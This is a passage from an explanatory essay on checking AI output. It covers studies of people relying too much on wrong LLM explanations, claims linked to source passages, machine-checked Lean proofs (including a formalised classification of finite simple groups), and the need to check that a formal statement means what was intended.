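An earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers found a similar problem. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared AI explanations of whether a claim was true with passages from a search engine. People checked claims faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving them both explanations and passages worked no better than passages alone. Arguments for and against each claim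 reduced the overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with the passages.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. But contradictions are an unreliable safeguard, because developers who polish explanations may remove them and leave the wrong answers.

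A source also has to be easy to use. If an AI cites a 200-page report, finding the relevant figure may take longer than the reader is willing to spend. For *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) interviewed five professionals who make or advise on business decisions. One wanted the AI to "show me exactly where, which table and which data point". The researchers built a system that links each claim to passages in a report and labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral. In a study with 13 people, independent raters preferred the justifications participants wrote with this system to those they wrote with ChatGPT. This comparison doesn't show whether the links helped people catch false claims.

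The label on a passage is also AI output and may be wrong, so the reader still has to check the passage. Even a correct citation can mislead if it points to an outdated source, such as an old expenses policy.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics allows the most complete form of checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation. The software expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI found the proof, and whether they found it by insight, trial and error, or luck.

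A Lean proof is therefore the extreme case of a reviewable trail. A machine can check every step, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, even if the theorem is true. The violin solution, which reached the right answer for a wrong reason, could not pass such a test.

This makes it possible to check arguments that hardly anyone could read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof that lists them all runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

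People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The theorem is then trivial, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept a one-line proof because every step is valid, but that proof would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

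A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, but this still takes expertise. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, covers several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a formal statement has to define them all correctly. If one definition were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than the one mathematicians wanted to prove. The AI reviewers that missed the wrong method for interpolating rates had a similar difficulty, because whether code is right depends on what its users meant it to do.

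A theorem can be correctly stated and validly proved without anyone understanding why it is true. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work.

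Fok and Weld's argument concerns whether a person can verify an answer, so it doesn't cover this need. A Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know which ideas make it work. An author who understands the theorem is also more likely to notice a wrong definition. A video is a weak test of understanding because an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation. Questions from another expert would be harder to prepare for, but they would take up much of the time that machine checking saves.
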